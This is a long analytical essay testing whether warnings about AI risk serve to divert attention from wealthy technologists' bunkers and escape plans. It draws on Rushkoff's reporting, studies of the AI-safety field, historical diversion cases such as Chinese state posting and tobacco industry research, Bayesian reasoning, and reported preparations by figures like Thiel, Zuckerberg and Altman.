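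Rushkoff's story has stayed fairly stable, but his description of the five men changed slightly. In *How tech's richest plan to save themselves after the apocalypse*, Rushkoff (2018) placed them in "the hedge fund world". By 2022, when his book *Survival of the Richest* came out with "tech billionaires" in its subtitle, he placed them in the "tech investing and hedge-fund world". This means that the best-known evidence about technology's elite may mostly concern financiers, though it doesn't suggest that he made the meeting up.

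The head of a brokerage firm had almost finished an underground bunker system and wanted to know how he would keep control of his guards once money was worthless. The men discussed locking up the food with combinations that only they knew, putting disciplinary collars on the guards, or replacing them with robots. Rushkoff lists six disasters under "the event": environmental collapse, social unrest, a nuclear explosion, a solar storm, a virus and a malicious computer hack. Rogue AI isn't on the list, and the closest the men came to discussing it was their idea of using robots as guards.

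The meeting gives some support to the view that the rich are preparing for something other than AI. But it took place no later than 2018, when AI risk was still a specialist subject, and five men are too few to represent the rich as a whole.

Rushkoff attributes what he heard to an outlook he calls "The Mindset", whose adherents believe that with enough money and technology they can escape disasters they helped to cause. He says they are working on an "insulation equation" to determine whether they can earn enough to protect themselves from the damage they do by earning it. He says they talked in the desert less about air filters than about sovereignty and autonomy, and he concluded that they wanted a justification more than a design for a shelter.

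In *The Apocalyptic Delusions of the Silicon Valley Elite* (Current Affairs, 2023), Rushkoff goes further and calls climate change "more the excuse" for fantasies that these men have had since they were young. In *Going Meta* (2022), he says the same of pandemics, authoritarianism and social unrest, and thinks the men want to rise above everybody else, whether in a bunker, on Mars or as a mind uploaded to a computer. This is a problem for the combined claim, which needs a real disaster that the owners have in mind and the public doesn't. If Rushkoff is right, the owners wanted to leave first and found their reasons afterwards, so there may be no such disaster to uncover.

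*Doomsday bunkers, Mars and the Mindset*, a favourable review of Rushkoff's book in The Conversation, points out that he didn't interview any of the billionaires he writes about and so "doesn't really know what motivates them". He presents the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein as a model billionaire prepper, for example, though there is no record of Epstein saying he expected society to collapse or planning for it. The review also criticises Rushkoff's idea of the Mindset as too vague, since it sometimes means libertarianism and at other times growth, colonialism or narcissism.

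Rushkoff, the writer most often cited for the view that elites are preparing to escape, also worried that his anecdote was distracting people from his argument. While he was promoting the book in September 2022, interviewers mostly wanted to hear about the bunkers and the shock collars. Rushkoff (2022), in *Catastrophe is Just the Figure*, complained that fascination with disasters and billionaires' escape plans can stop people from noticing the ordinary conditions that produce the disasters, such as children mining metals for electronics. He thinks shelters are real and dangerous, but also "oddly reassuring", because they give people something to point at.

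### A fear they keep to themselves

Rushkoff says in *Going Meta* that rich technologists are "deathly afraid" of AI because it is the one thing that might do to them what they hope to do to everyone else. One man asked him to keep the man's comments about AI off the record, in case a future AI read the book and identified him as an enemy. In *Is AI the next Dumbwaiter?*, Rushkoff (2025) describes a social media app's co-founder who had removed every negative remark about AI from his public comments and wouldn't even mention the subject in emails. The co-founder hadn't considered that a clever AI might notice the gap until Rushkoff asked him about it. In *‘We will coup whoever we want!’*, published in November 2023, Rushkoff wrote of the AIs that Sam Altman "helped build and now fears".

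These stories are second-hand, and the first two are so alike that they may concern the same person. If they are accurate, they describe men whose fear made them *less* willing to talk about AI in public, and a man who deletes his own warnings isn't using them to distract anyone. We can learn little from these stories about the people who do speak up, except that fear of AI is common enough in those circles that a public warning could be sincere.

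The book also connects AI with the shelters more directly. According to The Conversation, Rushkoff reports that the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Mark Cuban worry that people who lose their jobs to AI could form mobs and attack billionaires. On this account, the rich would need shelters from a revolt caused by AI, so a warning about AI and jobs would draw attention to the reason for the shelters.

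The news site Decrypt has since reported that Rushkoff, on a podcast hosted by Arden Leigh, described optimism about AI as a smokescreen, though "smokescreen" may be Decrypt's word rather than his. This is close to the claim under test, except that the claim treats alarm about AI as the distraction. The notes published with the episode, Leigh's *Douglas Rushkoff*, mention the mindset of billionaires and the future of work, which is consistent with Decrypt's report but doesn't confirm it.

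The idea is at least consistent with his writing. In his 2025 essay, he says that technology companies pose as champions of runaway progress when they really want to preserve their monopolies. He compares AI to the dumbwaiter, a small lift for food, which spared Thomas Jefferson's guests the sight of the enslaved people who prepared their dinner. He argues that talk of automation similarly hides the people who mine the minerals and label the data. His theory is about hidden labour and has little to do with bunkers, but it has the same structure as Latour's, in which a cheerful story keeps people from seeing what the powerful are doing.

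### Prophets and survivalists

The journalist Naomi Klein and the film-maker and organiser Astra Taylor focus more on politics than on psychology. In *The rise of end times fascism*, an essay published in The Guardian in April 2025, they argued that the far right had adopted a kind of survivalism in which the chosen few expect a catastrophe and prepare to live through it. They expanded the essay into a book, *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World*, published in September 2026. On the book's page, Klein describes people who make the world unliveable "through climate chaos and job-consuming AI" while preparing to protect themselves from the results. Their refuges include private islands, Mars and whole nations that fortify themselves against outsiders.

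Klein and Taylor therefore put AI among the causes of the damage, alongside fossil fuels, rather than treating it as something that hides the damage. They are also suspicious of alarm, but for a different reason from Latour's or Rushkoff's. Klein mentions "tech oligarchs" who say they are summoning demons with their machines, and groups them with religious extremists who welcome each disaster as a sign that the messiah is coming. In her view, both offer the public a dark prophecy in place of a future.

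This fits an executive who announces that his product may kill everyone and then goes back to building it. It fits AI-safety researchers much less well, since many of them don't want such a product built. Klein's summary doesn't mention the researchers separately, but the distinction matters because people can predict a disaster either to sell something or to persuade others to prevent it.

The trade reviewers Kirkus and Booklist both gave the book starred reviews, and Kirkus praised it for linking apocalyptic thinking in technology, politics and religion. A sceptic might question that link, since a Christian who expects the Rapture and an investor who expects a pandemic may both stockpile food without sharing an ideology. Klein herself says the movement is full of conflicts and contradictions. But her summary doesn't depend on secrecy, because she and Taylor describe people who announce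 their prophecies and act on them. They believe the movement will weaken as the public learns more about it.

### Inside the field

Writers who begin with elite bunkers tend to discuss AI safety only when a billionaire mentions it, but other scholars have studied the field directly. In 2024, the information scholar Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed's team examined four places where people in AI safety form and spread their ideas: web forums and career advice, attempts to forecast AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

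They found that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get advice from an organisation that recommends it as a career, enter a competition judged by people who share the community's assumptions, and then take a job at an AI company or a policy institute. Later newcomers then read the student's work. Members of this community now work throughout industry, universities and government circles, so their ideas reach public debate through several sources and can look like the conclusions of independent experts.

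Ahmed and her colleagues treat these people as sincere. They complain that moral conviction and claims to knowledge have become so entangled that outsiders find it hard to assess the claims. This doesn't show that the claims are wrong, since people can recruit energetically for true beliefs too. But it does help explain why there is so much talk about AI risk, without any reference to elites' shelters.

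Ahmed and her colleagues' work could perhaps support a latent-function argument, because AI safety has received a great deal of money and donors influence which ideas survive. Rich donors may have kept funding the field partly because it suited the rich. But it might suit them in many ways, such as by protecting an investment, earning them prestige, or reducing a danger they truly fear. The argument would need evidence that AI safety also keeps people from asking about bunkers, which Ahmed and her colleagues didn't investigate.

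In their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres instead traced ideas and people through seven overlapping movements. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, their followers hope to improve or replace humanity with technology, or want to protect the enormous future they think technology makes possible. Gebru and Torres argued that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost any intellectual task, has roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

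Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test whether a general intelligence is safe, because nobody has specified what it is supposed to do. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is supposed to do. Gebru and Torres think companies then use words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. This last claim resembles Gebru's 2023 accusation of diversion, but most of the paper depends on believers being sincere. If they were only pretending to believe in a future among the stars, their belief would not explain well the money and effort that go into reaching it.

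The history can't establish whether AI is dangerous, because a worry can grow out of disreputable ideas and still be correct. It does show one connection between AI safety and escape. Several of the seven movements look forward to space colonies and uploaded minds, which Rushkoff considers the Mindset's version of heaven. The hope of leaving the human condition behind and the fear that AI will end it both come from the same circles. But people in these circles have published their hopes in books, papers and manifestos for decades, and people don't usually publish what they want to hide.

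Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, is more concerned with critics. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, he coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims about its products but presents the promised benefits as horrors. His examples include writers who believed social media companies' boasts about controlling people's behaviour and then warned about that control. He based the argument on his reading of such critics and didn't measure whether their warnings helped sales.

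A critic can be sincere and still produce criti-hype that helps market a technology. Vinsel has harshly criticized people who sound the alarm over AI, and Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes him as saying that two of them "bloviate free of empirical inquiry". His idea explains how alarm might advertise AI, as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna also argue. But advertising draws attention to a product, and the theory gives no reason to think that alarm about AI would draw attention away from elites' shelters.

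It may even apply to the people who write about shelters. Rushkoff meant his article to ridicule the businesses that sell to billionaire preppers, but after he published it, some of them contacted him. An estate agent who specialised in disaster-proof property, a developer of underground homes and a security firm all hoped that he would introduce them to the five men.

### From denial to alarm

In Latour's theory, denial hides the elite's escape, and in the remark attributed to Rushkoff, optimism hides it. Both lead people to believe that nothing is wrong, so they have no reason to look for lifeboats, whatever the actual danger is. The claim that AI alarm hides the escape needs a different mechanism, because a warning alerts people to danger. On Latour's ship, the orchestra would stop playing and an officer would shout that there was a fire in the engine room. Some passengers would then go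 up on deck and see the lifeboats leaving.

Warnings about AI can distract the public from elite preparations only if elites are preparing for a different danger, and Rushkoff's reporting makes even that hard to show. The five men he describes had half a dozen disasters in mind, and Hoffman and Cuban apparently fear a revolt that AI would cause. If owners build one shelter for many dangers, the public learns part of the reason for it from a warning about any of them.

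The dates don't fit well either. Latour has the elites start to withdraw in the 1980s or 1990s. His footnote on gated communities cites Evan Osnos's article on doomsday preparation among the super-rich, which *The New Yorker* published in January 2017. The extinction statement that made AI alarm front-page news came more than six years later. AI alarm can't have hidden a departure that magazine readers already knew about. At most, the same people or interests could have switched from climate denial to AI alarm once denial became harder to believe. That would be the most natural way to extend Latour's theory to AI, but it would be a new historical claim and would need its own evidence that someone made the switch.

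The change also deprives an investigator of the best clue. Climate denial was false and Exxon's own research contradicted it, which raised the obvious question of why the company was denying climate change. A warning about AI may be true. Even if it is false, the person who gave it may have believed it, which is a simpler explanation than a plan to hide a bunker.

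## What would prove that one public debate hides another matter?

Governments and companies sometimes change the subject on purpose, and people occasionally catch them. We can tell roughly from how they were caught what evidence the claim about AI safety would need. It would need much more than Latour had for his hypothesis about climate denial, but not an impossible amount.

### Emails from a propaganda office

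People long suspected that the Chinese government paid commenters to pose as ordinary citizens on social media. They called these commenters the "50 cent party", after the fee they supposedly earned per post. Nearly all the journalists and academics who wrote about the commenters' job thought it was to argue with the government's critics.

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) uses better evidence, because an anonymous blogger had published two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. Many of the emails contained copies of posts that workers had submitted to claim credit. The researchers extracted 43,757 posts and found that government offices had produced more than 99 per cent of them. None of a random sample of 200 argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country.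 About 80 per cent of the posts were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs.

The posts also came in bursts. After riots in the western region of Xinjiang in 2013, the office sent an email at 5.30 p.m. highlighting three popular posts about the unrest. By 8 p.m. it had told the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

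To find out whether other districts did the same, King and colleagues picked out suspicious accounts across China and sent them friendly messages asking whether the owner had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Of those who replied, 59 per cent said yes. For comparison, they put the same question to known members from the leaked emails, of whom 57 per cent said yes, and to accounts that almost certainly didn't belong to members, of which only 19 per cent did. The researchers estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. When an early draft of the paper attracted attention, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily* defended public opinion guidance and didn't deny the findings.

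Even this evidence has gaps. The emails include an instruction to staff to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events", which is less explicit than an order to distract people from a riot. King and colleagues inferred the purpose from what the posts contained and when they appeared. They also considered other explanations, such as unmotivated propaganda workers doing their usual cheerleading. We know who wrote the posts and when, and they were very likely meant to distract people, but King and colleagues couldn't measure whether they did.

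The case should also make suspicious people a little more careful. Those who suspected the government of posting in secret were right, but they misjudged what it was posting. They also often accused the wrong people of belonging to the 50 cent party, including a comedian and a former chief economist of the World Bank.

### A president's tweets

In *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion*, Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020) had no leaked documents, so they used timing to test whether Donald Trump tweeted to draw attention away from special prosecutor Robert Mueller's investigation of possible links between Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. For each day of Trump's first two years in office, they counted mentions of Russia or Mueller in *The New York Times* and on ABC's evening news. They also counted how often his tweets included "China", "jobs" or "immigration", words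 they chose to represent his favourite subjects.

On days with more coverage of the investigation, Trump tweeted more about these subjects, with roughly one extra mention for every five extra ABC headlines. Coverage of the investigation then tended to fall the next day. For every two extra mentions in his tweets, the next day's *Times* tended to have nearly one fewer mention of Russia or Mueller.

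Patterns like this can arise by accident, so the researchers repeated the analysis with five subjects that didn't threaten Trump, including skiing and gardening. For every pair of words in his tweets, they checked whether the pair became more common when a subject was in the news and whether coverage of that subject then fell. Only 2 of 7,425 tests showed both, a rate about 40 times lower than for the Mueller investigation.

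The comparison with Brexit, another harmless subject, was less clear. Trump's use of his three favourite words showed no reliable connection with Brexit coverage, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true connection could have been as strong as for Mueller. The evidence that newspapers covered Mueller less after Trump used these words is also weaker than the evidence that he used them more after Mueller coverage, and in some versions of the analysis the drop in coverage isn't statistically significant. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could be responsible, and that they can't tell whether Trump was following a strategy or acting on instinct.

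Someone could try the same method on AI. They would need a list of dates when embarrassing news about elites' shelters came out, and a record of what the owners and their allies said about AI over the next few days. They would also need a comparison with other embarrassing news, since executives who talk about AI all the time will also talk about it after a story about bunkers.

### The tobacco papers

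Tobacco companies left a much plainer record of their intentions. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* explains that whistleblowers and lawsuits brought out internal documents showing that the industry knew smoking was dangerous and hid the danger. Researchers published the first study based on such documents in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. That was four decades after the campaign began.

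In 1954, the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies and the public relations man John W. Hill set up a research committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill had persuaded them that it was better to pay for science that sowed doubt than to shun science. Some of the industry's later research concerned real problems. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes a 1997 draft in which an industry research centre listed reasons to fund work on asthma, including that it was becoming more common in inner cities. Meanwhile, Philip Morris was citing studies that linked children's breathing problems to damp homes, infections and gas cookers instead of cigarette smoke.

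The closest parallel to the claim about AI comes from China. *“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China* finds that British American Tobacco funded and promoted the Beijing Liver Foundation to shift attention from tobacco to liver disease. According to the paper, tobacco companies also tried to draw journalists away from a 1992 international conference on tobacco and health in Buenos Aires with concerts and football matches that promoted childhood immunisation and AIDS awareness.

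Liver disease and AIDS were real dangers, and doctors who warned about them could be sincere. So showing that AI is dangerous, or that AI-safety researchers mean what they say, doesn't refute the claim of deliberate diversion, because somebody else could still be paying to amplify their warnings for another reason. But a company might also support a liver charity to earn goodwill, and an outsider couldn't have told the difference from the donation alone. The proof of diversion came from what the company wrote about it in private.

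### The bunker under the Greenbrier

The secret shelter under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, is the only one of these cases that involves an actual bunker. The US government began building it in 1958, at President Eisenhower's request, so that Congress could keep meeting during a nuclear war. It had about 1,100 beds, meeting halls for both chambers and a six-month supply of food. Hotel staff and guests heard that the enormous excavation was for a conference centre, which was partly true. NPR's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011) reports that thousands of people attended events in one of the halls without realising it was part of a bunker.

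The people who maintained Congress's secret Cold War bunker posed as television repairmen at a hotel. *Touring the secret Cold War bunker that Congress never used* (Smerconish, 2018) reports that, according to a guide, about a fifth of their work really was fixing the hotel's televisions. Some clues were visible to outsiders. Local people kept asking the hotel's historian why a town of 3,000 needed a 7,000-foot runway. He knew nothing about the bunker and mostly told them there was no such thing.

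In 1992 the journalist Ted Gup asked the hotel for a room in the wing that concealed the bunker. The request alarmed the hotel's president, Ted Kleisner, because guests never asked for that wing, according to Deseret News' *Hotel executive tried to stop story but government wouldn't help*. Gup later showed Kleisner five large steel hinges sticking out of a wall that hid a blast door. Kleisner laughed and said Gup was looking at an expansion joint. The repair firm's first manager, then 76 and retired, also stuck to his story.

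Congressional leaders asked *The Washington Post* not to publish Gup's article about the bunker. The *Post* refused, and *The Washington Times* published the story first. The leaders then confirmed the bunker's existence in a joint statement and said that "very few in Congress or the executive branch" had known about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker*. Deseret News' *U.S. maintains secret bunker for top officials* reports that the House majority leader called the bunker a Cold War relic that probably ought to be mothballed.

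Gup had physical evidence, and an official admission confirmed it. The denials he met along the way were worthless, so a denial from a shelter's owner today shouldn't count for much either. But his story proved only concealment, and the claim about AI also requires evidence that the public debate serves as a distraction. The government hid the bunker behind a conference centre and a fake repair firm, without needing the public to worry about some other catastrophe. If a reporter found a secret shelter belonging to the head of an AI company, she would still have to connect it with what he says about AI.

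The Greenbrier also counts against the argument that warnings lead people to ask about preparations. Americans worried about nuclear war for decades, and many built backyard shelters, but this didn't lead the public to the one under the hotel. A well-disguised shelter can stay undiscovered while people are alarmed about a disaster, even if their alarm does nothing to hide it.

### If nobody intends it

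In the latent-function version of the claim, nobody plans the diversion, so no memo could prove this version and the absence of a memo can't refute it. Testing it requires another kind of evidence.

In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949), the American sociologist Robert Merton distinguished manifest functions, which participants intend and recognise, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. His best-known example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremony doesn't bring rain, but it helps hold the group together by gathering its scattered members for a common activity.

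Showing that a practice benefits some group isn't enough to explain it, because nearly everything benefits somebody. Heavy snow is good for people who sell shovels, but that doesn't explain why it snows. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster argued that a benefit explains a practice only under strict conditions. The practice must produce the benefit, the people who carry on the practice must not intend the benefit, and the group that benefits must not recognise that the practice is the cause. Above all, the benefit must help keep the practice going through a feedback mechanism that involves that group. Elster complained that sociologists often stop after finding a benefit.

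Natural selection is the standard example of such a mechanism. Animals with useful traits leave more offspring, so the traits spread, although no animal planned it. Competition can similarly make a profitable habit more common among firms, when one company adopts it by chance and its rivals go bankrupt.

For AI safety, the mechanism might work through donors. Suppose rich people fund many projects on future disasters without thinking about their own shelters. Projects on who would get a place in a shelter make the donors uncomfortable, so they renew fewer of those grants. They keep funding projects on rogue machines, which don't make them uncomfortable. Ten years later, experts on rogue machines appear constantly in the newspapers and hardly anyone studies shelters. Nobody planned this, but there would be so much talk about rogue machines partly because it is useful to the donors. A researcher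 could test this by comparing renewal rates for the two kinds of project, and by checking whether talk about AI safety grew as quickly where rich donors weren't involved. If the donors noticed the pattern and began to encourage it, the diversion would become deliberate.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster was asking for too much. He argued that people can have good reason to believe that a benefit explains something before they know how. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. This seems right, but those naturalists had many species to compare. Using Cohen's argument here would also require many cases, because a single case such as AI can't establish that alarms tend to last when they suit the rich and fade when they don't.

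### What a clue is worth

People who suspect a diversion often begin by pointing out that somebody benefits from it. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show why this is weak evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that technology executives promote AI-safety talk to divert attention from their own preparations. Of 10,000 imaginary worlds that fit what she knows, the executives are doing this in 500. She then learns that they benefit from the talk. They would be 95 per cent likely to benefit if they were diverting attention, but also 70 per cent likely if they weren't, because powerful people benefit from most things. She would therefore find the benefit in 475 of the 500 worlds with a diversion and in 6,650 of the 9,500 without one. The diversion is real in 475 of these 7,125 worlds, so its probability has risen from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent.

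Now suppose she starts again from 5 per cent and finds an internal memo ordering the diversion. If the plot is real, her chance of finding one is only 20 per cent, since careful plotters write little down. If there is no plot, the chance is 0.2 per cent, to allow for forgeries and jokes. She would find a memo in 100 of the 500 worlds with a plot and in 19 of the 9,500 without one. The probability of a deliberate diversion is now 100 out of 119, or about 84 per cent.

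This is an application of Bayes's theorem. If $D$ is the diversion and $E$ is the evidence, then

$$P(D \mid E)=\frac{P(E \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(E \mid D)\,P(D)+P(E \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. The memo is 100 times more likely if the claim is true, but the benefit is only about 1.4 times more likely. King and colleagues used the same reasoning when they also put their question to people who almost certainly weren't in the 50 cent party. A "yes" from a suspected member was informative only because these people said "yes" much less often.

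The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If fake memos were ten times as common, finding one would raise the probability to only about 34 per cent. Failing to find a memo would lower the probability only from 5 per cent to about 4. Not finding one would be stronger evidence if a court had forced the companies to hand over their files, because any memo that existed would then be more likely to turn up. Ten articles observing that executives benefit from talk about AI safety should not count as ten pieces of evidence, because they all repeat the same clue.

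### How long secrets last

A common objection to conspiracy theories is that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this into a formula. If $N$ people know a secret and each has a small chance $p$ of giving it away in any year, the probability $L$ that it has leaked after $t$ years is

$$L = 1-e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^{N}\right)}$$

The term $(1-p)^N$ is the chance that all $N$ people keep quiet for a year. Subtracting it from 1 gives a yearly leak rate, and the rest of the formula converts that rate into the probability of a leak within $t$ years.

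Grimes estimated $p$ from three exposed scandals: the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, the Tuskegee study in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. His estimates range from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million. At the lowest estimate, about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5 per cent chance of a leak. For a secret kept a hundred years, the limit falls to 125 people.

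Under the formula, the chance that a deliberate diversion would leak depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 5,000 AI-safety researchers all knew of the plot, the chance of a leak within ten years would be about 18 per cent with the lowest estimate and over 99 per cent with the highest. If only 20 executives knew, and everybody else was sincere, it would be less than 0.1 per cent with the lowest estimate and under 5 per cent with the highest. "Somebody would have talked" is therefore a fair reply to a theory in which the whole field is lying, but a poor reply to one in which a few people exploit the honest worries of others.

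The main objection to the model is that all three scandals came to light, so the sample leaves out secrets that were kept. Grimes concedes that this may make his estimates of $p$ too high. He replies that some of his other assumptions favor the conspirators, such as counting all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as if they knew about the surveillance. This lowers the estimate, but nobody knows whether it lowers it enough to make up for the missing cases.

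Another problem with the 2016 formula is that the calculated probability that the secret has leaked can fall as conspirators die, even though a leak can't be undone. Grimes fixed this in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) by restating the model so that the risk accumulates over time.

### Which suspicions deserve a hearing

Several philosophers have argued that it is a mistake to dismiss conspiracy theories as a class. Charles Pigden pointed out in 1995 that history is full of conspiracies, so a belief can't be irrational merely because it involves one. On this view, each theory should be judged on its evidence, and some are worth investigating before the evidence is available. Gup, for example, wouldn't have gone to look for a bunker under a hotel if he had assumed that governments don't hide them there.

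Brian Keeley warned in 1999 that believers in a conspiracy theory can always explain missing evidence by saying that more people are involved in the cover-up. Each time they do this, they have to distrust another group, and eventually they have no reason to trust anybody, including the sources on which they based the theory.

Smerconish ran into a mild form of this problem at the Greenbrier. The official story in 2018 was that the old bunker had become a tourist attraction and a data-storage site. But he saw no more than half of it on his tour, and he wondered why data storage needed 42,000 gallons of diesel. He emailed Gup to ask whether the bunker might still be in use. Gup replied that a retired bunker would be the perfect cover for a working one, but he didn't think this one was. Smerconish's question was reasonable, and an inspection could answer it. But if the inspectors found only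 computers and he took that as a sign of how good the cover was, further investigation would have little point.

The suspicion about AI safety should be tested the same way, by stating in advance what each version predicts. Deliberate diversion is the only version that could be true even if the public wasn't distracted, because an attempt to divert attention can fail.

| | Deliberate diversion | Latent function | Side effect |
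|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People hide their preparations, or their reasons for promoting AI-safety talk | Nobody needs to keep a secret | Nobody needs to keep a secret |
| Timing | Promoters push AI warnings harder when news about elite preparations threatens them, and not after other news | Over years, talk that suits the powerful outlasts talk that doesn't | Attention to other matters drops when AI-safety news breaks, whoever started it |
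| Private documents | Orders, budgets or messages give diversion as the purpose | Records show support going to talk that suits the powerful, with no plan to divert | Records show editors or officials choosing between subjects, with no plan to divert |
| Public attention | Attention to elite preparations falls if the plan works | Attention to elite preparations falls, and this helps keep AI-safety talk going | Attention to elite preparations or other dangers falls because of AI-safety talk |

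## What have wealthy technologists prepared, and have they hidden it?

Sam Altman disclosed his preparations himself, while listing his hobbies. In a passage from *The New Yorker* reproduced by SFist (2016), he mentions racing cars and rented planes, then "one odd one", preparing for survival. He said he had guns, gold, gas masks, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water and some land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to. We have only his word for this, but he had little reason to make it up.

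He also said that the disasters he and his friends worried about most were the release of a lethal synthetic virus, an attack by AI, and a nuclear war over scarce resources. He said most about the virus. A Dutch laboratory had made bird flu far more contagious, and he thought this meant the chance of somebody releasing a deadly virus within twenty years was no longer zero. His supplies suit the AI disaster least. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, and a gas mask might help against germs or poison, but neither would be much use against an AI that could outwit everyone on Earth.

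Altman told Business Insider in an email that most people with such theories don't think the world will end, but see "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for", meaning a small chance of something very bad. He has reportedly since spoken of having reinforced basements, which would add construction to a list of supplies and land.

Other men in the industry were equally open with *The New Yorker*. According to Quartz, Steve Huffman, who runs Reddit, had laser eye surgery because glasses would be hard to replace if society broke down. Marvin Liao, a venture capitalist, bought weapons and took archery lessons. Antonio García Martínez, formerly of Facebook, bought five acres on an island and stocked the land with generators and thousands of rounds of ammunition. Many well-paid professionals outside the elite could afford much of this.

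### Thiel's passport and Zuckerberg's basement

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, has made much more extensive preparations and said much less about them. Abgottspon (2026) reports in *Comment les milliardaires de la tech se préparent* that Thiel became a citizen of New Zealand in 2011 after spending 12 days there. Applicants normally need about 1,350 days. Officials used a rarely used exception for Thiel, who had invested in the country and donated money after the Christchurch earthquake. The public found out only years later.

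Thiel also wanted to build accommodation for 24 guests near Lake Wanaka, in the south of the country. The authorities turned him down in 2022 because the building would have damaged a protected landscape, according to Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando* (2026). Abgottspon calls the project a luxury bunker, whereas Exame describes a property with a partly buried structure. That feature does not establish that it was a bunker, because architects also bury parts of buildings to make them less conspicuous, and the number of guests could suggest a hotel.

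More recently, Thiel paid $12 million for a house in Buenos Aires. Abgottspon says *The New York Times* described Argentina as his "plan B", but the phrase isn't a quotation from Thiel. He has called New Zealand "the future", which he could have said as a survivalist or as an investor. So there is good evidence that he acquired citizenship and property abroad, but much weaker evidence of what he thinks he may need to flee.

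Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, has admitted to having a shelter but denies that it is for doomsday. His estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai covers about 1,400 acres, and work there may have started as early as 2014, according to the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* (October 2025). The BBC relies on *Wired* for the details that the shelter would have its own energy and food supplies and that builders had to sign nondisclosure agreements. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2024 whether he was making a doomsday bunker, he said no and described the space of about 5,000 square feet as "just like a little shelter, it's like a basement".

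Zuckerberg's answer confirms reports that he has a large underground room that can serve as a shelter. He and the reporters disagree about whether to call it a bunker and about what he would be sheltering from. He might have a hurricane or an intruder in mind, and he has not named a global disaster as the reason for the room.

He has also reportedly spent $110 million on 11 properties in Palo Alto, California, where he apparently added another 7,000 square feet underground. The building permits refer to basements, though some neighbours use the word "bunker". The permits are better evidence of what he built than the neighbours' descriptions, but applicants don't have to explain why they want a basement.

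### The bunker that was for AI

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, is the only one of these men whose reported plan was specifically a response to AI. The journalist Karen Hao writes in her book on OpenAI that he became convinced in mid-2023 that researchers were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI). At a meeting that summer, he suggested a shelter for the company's top scientists and reportedly said, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", though the BBC notes that it's unclear whom he meant by "we".

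The public learned of the remark from Hao's reporting, not from Sutskever. Fortune (2025) asked him and OpenAI for comment when it covered excerpts from the book, and neither responded. Even if the quotation is accurate, it records only a proposal, and nothing in the reports shows that anyone began building a bunker. The remark also counts against the view that fear of AI is a cover for other fears, because Sutskever was talking to colleagues rather than the public and he connected the bunker with AI.

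Some people with less money do prepare for AI in particular. Holistic News summarises an article by Business Insider reporter Rob Price about preppers who fear the technology, including an AI researcher who asked Price to call him "Henry". His case shows that someone can seriously prepare for an AI disaster, but it isn't evidence about the billionaires.

### Hoffman's guess

Nearly every article about elite shelters repeats an estimate from Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder. Osnos (2017) asked him, for the *New Yorker*, what share of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some level of "apocalypse insurance", meaning a hideaway in the United States or abroad. Hoffman replied, "I would guess fifty-plus per cent", and in the same sentence compared the decision to buying a holiday home.

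According to a longer quotation in The American Conservative, Hoffman learned the phrase "apocalypse insurance" when a friend asked whether he was going to get it, and he didn't understand the question. He hadn't surveyed anyone, so his guess presumably drew on what other rich people had told him. It could be too high if people with hideaways like to talk about them, or too low if they keep quiet.

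The comparison with a holiday home is a bigger problem because it makes the category very wide. A billionaire would count as having apocalypse insurance if he bought a ranch in Montana for the fishing and thought it would also be a good place to wait out a riot. Most billionaires probably own a house somewhere remote. If so, the figure would mostly measure how many of them have thought of that house as a refuge.

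Later writers changed both the number and its meaning. By 24 January 2017, in some of the earliest coverage, domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* described the hideaway as a bunker. *What tech's survivalist billionaires should be doing instead*, from the Swiss business school IMD, did the same. blue News' *Wie sich die Tech-Milliardäre auf den Weltuntergang vorbereiten*, the German version of Abgottspon's article, presented Hoffman's minimum as a maximum.

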